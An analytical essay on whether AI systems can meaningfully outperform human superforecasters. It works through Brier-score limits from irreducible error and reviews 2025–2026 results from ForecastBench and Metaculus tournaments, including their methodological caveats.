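Some tasks depend partly on chance, which limits how much training can improve performance. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. During 2026, the best AI systems drew roughly level with the best human forecasters, so the test of the prediction is now whether they pull ahead.

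### The argument from irreducible error

Narayanan and Kapoor think human limitations, notably speed, are decisive in only a few real-world tasks. Machines dominate chess because it depends on fast calculation. In many other areas, Narayanan and Kapoor expect a high "irreducible error" that no machine could remove, because outcomes are partly random. They think people are already close to the smallest error possible.

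Hardly anyone disputes that world events are partly unpredictable. The disputed premise is that people are already near the limit.

### The best possible Brier score

The usual measure of a forecast is the *Brier score*, (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of an event and y is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster's score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Rabanser and colleagues used the same squared error to check agents' confidence in their own answers.

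Now suppose that a candidate's chance of winning an election, given everything a forecaster could find out, is q. Then:

expected score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The term (p − q)² is the forecaster's own error, which falls to zero if p equals q. The term q(1 − q) remains whatever the forecaster does. If q is 70%, the possibilities include:

| Forecast | Irreducible part | Forecaster's own error | Expected score |
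|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

A forecaster who is ten percentage points off loses only 0.01, so good forecasters get similar scores on uncertain questions, and even a perfect forecaster would beat them by very little.

Nobody can observe q, so nobody knows the best possible score on a real set of questions. That score also depends on what information a forecaster can get. Suppose public polls give each candidate in a group a 70% chance of winning, but three quarters of them really have a 90% chance and the rest have a 10% chance. A forecaster with private polls that distinguished the two kinds of candidate could average a score of 0.09 instead of 0.21. Some of the error that looks irreducible may therefore come from missing information.

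### How far above experts could a forecaster rise?

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala answers an older version of the argument, which holds that small measurement errors grow over time, so predicting further ahead can require exponentially more measurements and computing. Greater intelligence would then bring little benefit beyond a certain point. Sotala accepts that these limits apply to societies as well as the weather, but replies that this doesn't show that people are close to them.

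Sotala's review of research on expertise gives a reason to think that people may not be near the ceiling in forecasting world events. Chess masters and weather forecasters perform well, while intelligence analysts and stockbrokers perform badly. One explanation is feedback, since weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right. If political analysts do badly partly because they rarely get such feedback, some of their error is avoidable. This applies less to superforecasters, who have had many of their predictions scored.

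People have also misjudged the human limit before. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected experts' political and economic predictions from the 1980s on and found them barely better than chance. Tetlock later described a group, the superforecasters, who did much better, so the first result was not the limit of what people could predict.

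Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* gives a reason to expect a low limit on forecasting accuracy. Politics is harder to predict than the weather, it argues, because governments and companies react to one another's moves, while carrying an umbrella doesn't stop the rain. This would affect every forecaster, and it doesn't show how close people have come to the limit. A reply on the blog Astral Codex Ten points out that nobody can forecast the weather six months ahead, but that six-day forecasts are now good and much better than in 1990. The reply leaves open whether the limit is close to today's best forecasts or far beyond them.

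### ForecastBench

In 2025, the best models appeared to forecast better than the human crowd but did significantly worse than a group of experts. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested them on 464 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus.

The main ongoing comparison of AI with superforecasters is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock. It has two kinds of questions. *Market questions* come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and are often about one-off events. Software generates the *dataset questions* from records such as share prices and economic statistics.

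In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model, and 0.081 for superforecasters. The public's median forecast had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and at that rate they would match superforecasters in late 2026 (95% confidence interval December 2025 to January 2028). The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* later put the gap at 0.017 and projected that models would catch up in November 2026 (January 2026 to November 2027).

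Parity seems to have come slightly earlier than that. AI systems matched superforecasters on dataset questions in May 2026. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. The leading system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, so a gap this large would arise by chance 41% of the time if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Cassi's system was also the first model to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

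By October, ForecastBench was using an index on which perfect forecasts score 100 and answering 50% to every question scores 50. Harford gives scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialized AI systems and 62.8 for the public. Ordinary language models scored just over 61. This would put them slightly below the public, although about 20 models had ranked above the public a year earlier.

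All of these scores are far below 100, but the gap doesn't show how much room for improvement remains. If every question were as uncertain as an election with a 70% favourite, even a perfect forecaster would score only about 54.

### Tournaments on Metaculus

Metaculus has a team of ten professional forecasters (Pros) and a team of the ten best AI bots answer the same questions at the same time. Each team's answer to a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts. A negative score means that the Pros did better. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* gives the scores up to spring 2026, and Wilson's (2026) *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* gives the latest ones, published on December 1. The last interval in the table is estimated from Wilson's p-value of 0.935.

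| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The bots made no clear progress against the Pros in the first four seasons, then almost closed the gap within a year. The comparison used 93 questions in the second quarter of 2025 and 99 in spring 2026. In spring 2026, the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins. The summer result is so uncertain that either team could be several points better.

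People and bots also compete as individuals in the Metaculus Cup. In the spring 2026 cup, which had about fifty questions, people came first and second and an AI came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20, during the summer cup, a bot led with 661 points, the best person had 621, and AI held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with Preseen, the company whose bot came third in spring, but considers these results more like exhibition matches than strict tests. With so few questions, luck can easily decide who comes first.

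### Leaked answers and copied prices

Some earlier claims of parity came from *backtesting*, in which a system "predicts" events that have already happened, so its training data or web searches may reveal the answer. *AIA Forecaster*, for example, reported a Brier score of 0.108 on two past rounds of ForecastBench, compared with 0.111 for superforecasters. *AI Forecasting in 2026* notes that leaks affected 1.65% of that system's search results. The system's developers also ran a live test on 64 markets but acknowledged that this was too few to distinguish its accuracy from the market's. ForecastBench and Metaculus avoid leaks by asking about events that haven't happened yet.

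A system can also do well by copying other forecasters. On its market questions, ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price, which already combines many people's judgements. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the results of 527 forecasters as of August 11. At least 442 scored worse than the price they had been shown, so they would have done better to copy it. Even if all 527 were exactly as good as the price, about 26 would differ significantly from it at the 5% level by luck. After Dominus allowed for the number of tests, no forecaster demonstrably beat the price. An entry from Cassi and the superforecasters' median came closest.

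Parity on market questions therefore doesn't show that either an AI or the superforecasters could do as well without the price. Copying prices could also create a false ceiling, because the scores of AI systems that stayed close to prices set by people would level off near the human level even if much better forecasts were possible. Metaculus reduces this problem by hiding the Pros' forecasts from the bots.

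### Easy questions and an old baseline

Easy questions make forecasters' average scores more alike. Suppose 90 of 100 questions are about events with a 1% chance, and the other ten are toss-ups. A perfect forecaster would have an average Brier score of about 0.034. Someone who was right about the easy questions but badly wrong where judgement mattered, by 20 percentage points on every toss-up, would average 0.038.

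Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, makes a related objection. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) argues that dataset questions suit AI because they depend on long historical records and quick feedback. In April 2026, superforecasters still led on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. The objection was a fair criticism of claims that relied on dataset questions alone, but Cassi's system overtook the superforecasters on market questions by July.

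Good Judgment's other objection, in *Not So Fast*, still applies. The superforecasters on ForecastBench made their predictions in 2024, while the AI systems answer new questions. The Forecasting Research Institute adjusts the scores for difficulty, but it acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the result, but the Metaculus comparison, which doesn't have ForecastBench's weakness, doesn't show that AI is ahead either.

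### Single forecasters and teams

Teams have an advantage over individuals because their members' errors partly cancel out. In the example with a 70% favourite, forecasts of 50% and 90% each have an expected score of 0.25, but their average, 70%, has the best possible expected score, 0.21. An AI that beats most individuals may therefore still lose to a team, and Narayanan and Kapoor chose to compare AI with teams.

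Bots also score better as a team. In spring 2026, according to Metaculus, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while a team of ten bots scored −1.25. But adding weaker bots can cancel the benefit, and a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08. Nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot in spring, but only four did in summer.

### What would refute the prediction?

AI matching human forecasters doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because if people are near the limit, AI should catch up with them and then stop improving. To refute them, AI would have to beat a team of trained forecasters repeatedly and by a meaningful margin. Both sides would have to answer the same geopolitical questions at the same time, without seeing each other's forecasts. The Metaculus tournaments come close to this test, but they also include questions about subjects such as sport and Tesla's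 deliveries.

The test would also need about 650 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true AI lead of two points, if scores varied from question to question as much as they did in spring 2026. The researchers would have to decide in advance what lead counts as meaningful. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their prediction is imprecise on this point, because it isn't clear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as poor calibration. The human team's tools matter too. De Neufville says that top forecasters already use AI for research, so a human team with the latest models would be a much stronger opponent than one with the "simple automated tools" of the original prediction.

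Some signs already suggest that the limit is further away. De Neufville mentions that AI forecasters can't read some webpages that people can, and are sometimes too confident. If systems with these flaws can match the best people, fixing the flaws may put them ahead. Forecasts of AI progress are another sign. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated this progress every year, and that in summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. Errors that keep going in the same direction aren't just random, so forecasters could in principle correct them. But this second sign comes from only one subject, and not a geopolitical one.

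AI's parity with people on ordinary questions may not extend to conditional ones, such as how likely a stock market crash is if a particular party wins an election. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions about a year earlier, and that experts still consider the systems worse than top superforecasters. People therefore seem more robust to changes in the form of a question.

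### Limits of the task and limits of the machine

If chance sets the ceiling on forecasting accuracy, the ceiling applies to people and machines alike. A machine that reached it would tie with the best people, and neither more computing power nor a better brain would help. This would support a plateau near the human level in forecasting, but not the broader claim that limited resources keep machines from becoming more robust than people. In many everyday tasks, such as reading a form or finding a free appointment, few errors are unavoidable.

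If a machine's resources set the ceiling on its forecasting, that ceiling would rise with more computing power, data or time. Researchers could test this by giving a forecasting system more of each. If its scores stayed level while people with the same information did better, the limit would lie in the machine. If neither the system nor the people improved, the limit would more likely come from the questions or the available information.

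Even if AI were only as accurate as human forecasters, it could answer far more questions. Alexander writes that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. De Neufville estimates that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour, and says Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. A person who has no time to research a question, or can't read the evidence, has to guess. A machine could therefore be more accurate across a large set of questions, even if the best people could match it on any one of them.
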